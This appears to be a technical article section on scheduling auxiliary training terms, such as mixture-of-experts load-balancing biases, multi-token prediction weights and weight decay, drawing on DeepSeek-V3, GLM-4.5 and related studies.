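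Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, measures the gap between the largest and smallest bias in a layer. If one expert scores 0.1 higher than another on every token, their biases must differ by about 0.1 before their loads are equal. At the usual update speed of u = 0.001, the gap can widen by only 0.002 per step, so reaching that difference takes at least 50 steps.

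The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the balancing losses with the bias in a model with 229 billion parameters. Replacing the losses with the bias raised accuracy on GSM8K from 70.7% to 74.5% and on the coding test HumanEval from 40.2% to 46.3%, while MMLU fell from 68.3% to 67.2%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from a looser balancing requirement, which a loss can also provide, rather than from removing the interfering gradient. In a second DeepSeek experiment, using models with 1 billion parameters, validation loss was 2.258 with a loss that balanced every sequence, and 2.253 with either the bias or a loss that balanced only the whole batch. The 3-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern.

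Other results don't favour the bias, so removing the balancing loss is not a reliable improvement, even from the start of training. At 10.3 billion parameters, Teng and colleagues measured an average of 66.3% over seven tasks with the balancing loss and 64.3% with the bias. They used a bias speed of 0.01, ten times DeepSeek's, but the bias also did worse at 0.001 in a smaller model. Mellum2's developers found that balancing each sequence gave a slightly better loss in short runs, though they chose global balancing for its flexibility.

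### What DeepSeek and GLM changed late in training

In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict the next token and, through an additional module, the one after it. The second prediction has its own cross-entropy loss, weighted by a coefficient λ. After training, developers can discard the module or use it to generate text faster. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that adopted DeepSeek's design.

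DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5, whose settings appear in *GLM-4.5* (2025), followed nearly the same schedule.

| Setting | DeepSeek-V3 (14.8 trillion tokens) | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of multi-token prediction | 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens, then 0.1 | 0.3 for the first 15 trillion tokens, then 0.1 |
| Bias update speed | 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion tokens, then 0 | 0.001 for the first 15 trillion tokens, then 0 |
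| Balancing loss within each sequence | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

DeepSeek's ablations support using multi-token prediction but don't test lowering its weight. In the larger of two models, adding multi-token prediction raised HumanEval from 44.5% to 53.7% and GSM8K from 72.3% to 74.0%, but lowered MMLU from 67.5% to 66.6%. The comparison of balancing methods likewise tests the bias but not the decision to stop updating it. GLM's settings are so close to DeepSeek's that its developers probably adopted them from DeepSeek, so they are weak evidence that the schedule is good.

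The two changes in DeepSeek-V3 also coincided with changes in the learning rate, which was constant until 10 trillion tokens, when the prediction weight fell, and then declined tenfold until 14.3 trillion tokens, when the bias updates stopped. An improvement at either point could therefore have come from the learning rate.

A falling coefficient in a technical report doesn't prove that the auxiliary loss was taking over. Language-modelling loss rarely saturates on fresh text, and predicting the token after next is at least as hard to learn fully. If the two losses had gradients of equal length before weighting, the extra prediction would supply 23% of the summed weighted lengths at λ = 0.3 and 9% at λ = 0.1. It would have had a substantial influence from the start, and lowering λ may simply have devoted more of late training to next-token prediction, which is what matters when people use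 the model.

The bias updates more plausibly gain influence during training, though for a different reason. The learning rate scales the router's weight updates but not the bias step size u. When DeepSeek's learning rate had fallen from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, each bias step was ten times larger relative to the router's weight updates. Setting u to zero stops these steps from disturbing the routing and keeps the accumulated biases in place, so the correction remains but no longer adapts.

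Later models have changed the balancing method. Hernanz lists DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 as combining a bias with a balancing loss, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as using only a loss. Kimi K3's developers found that a fixed bias step adapts slowly or oscillates, so they recompute the biases from the previous batch's router scores. In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) make each step proportional to the load error, so the correction shrinks automatically near balance and there is one less reason to schedule turning it off.

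### When an auxiliary term does its work

The best-known evidence on timing concerns weight decay in older image classifiers. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained two kinds of network for 200 passes over the CIFAR-10 images. Stopping weight decay after about 100 passes did not measurably reduce accuracy. Starting it only after 50 passes raised the test error of one network from 5% to 7%. The weights still moved after each change, so the networks weren't stuck.

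Their learning-rate schedule may explain part of this. It shrank the rate by 3% per pass, so about 22% of the total learning rate remained after pass 50 and about 5% after pass 100. Since weight decay acts in proportion to ηλ, it had little remaining effect by the time they removed it. They saw similar behaviour when the rate fell in steps, but the test with a constant rate was inconclusive because the network didn't converge.

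Bjorck and colleagues replicated the result and attribute it to the effective learning rate, which stays high because early decay keeps the weights from growing at the start. To test this, they trained networks without weight decay and rescaled the weights after every pass to match those of a network trained with it. This roughly reproduced the accuracy of each schedule.

Removing an auxiliary term early is not always safe. In grokking, for example, weight decay can help the model generalize after it has fitted the training data.

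Another way to learn about timing is to let a program choose the weights. Navon, Achituve and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation*, introduced AuxiLearn, which sets them so as to lower the main loss on a small set of held-out examples. For a single auxiliary loss in a fully trained model, the effect of raising λ is

$$\frac{dM_{\text{held-out}}}{d\lambda} = -\,g_{\text{held-out}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_A$$

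Here $g_{\text{held-out}}$ is the main gradient on the held-out examples, $g_A$ is the auxiliary gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative result means more weight on the auxiliary loss would help. AuxiLearn approximates this quantity and updates the weights every several training steps.

This suits saturation better than gating by the cosine, because the gradient on held-out data can stay large as long as the model makes mistakes on that data.

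In one experiment, the main task was to label the objects in indoor scenes, and the auxiliary tasks were to estimate depth and surface direction. AuxiLearn gave more weight to the auxiliary tasks for about the first 50 steps, then mostly to the main task. A schedule that decays the auxiliary weights would impose the same order, but this result comes from only one dataset.

A second experiment tested whether the final weighting would have been enough by itself. Navon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize 200 bird species from five labelled images of each. They saved the best auxiliary network, which combines the losses, and retrained the classifier with that network frozen. Average accuracy over ten seeds fell from 46.7% to 40%, slightly below the 41.5% from equal weights. The changes during training therefore mattered, unlike on the molecule benchmark, where Gama and Grassi's frozen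 weights did as well as adaptive ones. With the full bird dataset, training on the main task alone gave the best accuracy, so a schedule helps less when labels for the main task are plentiful.

### Linear decay, a single drop or a trigger

A schedule can lower the auxiliary weight λ steadily, cut it once at a planned step, or cut it when a measurement crosses a threshold. The same choice arises when lowering a KL penalty's β and, in reverse, when adding a length penalty only after accuracy levels off.

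The table shows r, the ratio of the weighted auxiliary gradient to the main one, under each schedule. It assumes that the main gradient fades like 1/t, as cross-entropy's does on separable data, and that the auxiliary gradient has constant size before weighting. It also assumes that the auxiliary term is too weak to alter how the main gradient fades. λ is chosen so that r would reach 1 at the end of the run if the weight stayed fixed.

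| Schedule | 25% of run | 50% | 75% | End | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear decay to zero | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tenfold cut at two thirds of the run | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Tenfold cut when r reaches 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Linear decay keeps the ratio lowest here, but it weakens the term from the first step, when the term may be most useful. It also depends on the planned length of the run, so if the team extends training, the extra steps have no auxiliary term. Because λ changes constantly, it is hard to tell which value caused a later problem.

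A single drop in the coefficient is easier to study, because the run can be compared with one that continues from the same checkpoint with the old coefficient. The main risk is making the drop at the wrong time. The drop also makes the logs show a false improvement. If the multi-token loss is 2, cutting its weight from 0.3 to 0.1 immediately lowers the total loss by 0.4, even though the model has not changed.

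A trigger still works if a run saturates earlier or later than expected, but noise can set it off. Requiring several consecutive readings past the threshold reduces false alarms, and using a different threshold to restore the coefficient prevents rapid switching. The size of GRPO's reward gradient is unsuitable as the measurement because it doesn't distinguish success from failure.

Reducing λ without removing it may have no effect where Adam or group normalization cancels λ. In those cases, the schedule has to reach zero or the developer has to change the normalization. Lowering λ to zero slowly can also fail. Wang's agents had begun to collapse before their prediction reward reached zero.

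Lowering or removing a term can also bring back the problem it prevented. Expert imbalance can grow late in training even with balancing switched on. Hernanz cites Nemotron 3 Ultra, which used both a bias and a balancing loss. The busiest expert in the model's first mixture-of-experts layer received 4.8 times its fair share of tokens early in pretraining and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens. The median layer stayed near 1.2, so an average over layers would have hidden the problem. During reinforcement learning of MiMo-V2.6, the busiest expert in one layer reached 16 times its fair share, and the developers froze the router.

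DeepSeek's switch-off was comparatively cautious because it covered only the last 3% of the tokens, at a low learning rate, and left the small balancing loss on. A team that removes a term earlier should keep logging whatever the term controlled, such as the busiest expert's load in every layer, the weight norm or the entropy. It should also save a full checkpoint just before the change, because restoring the coefficient doesn't always repair the model.
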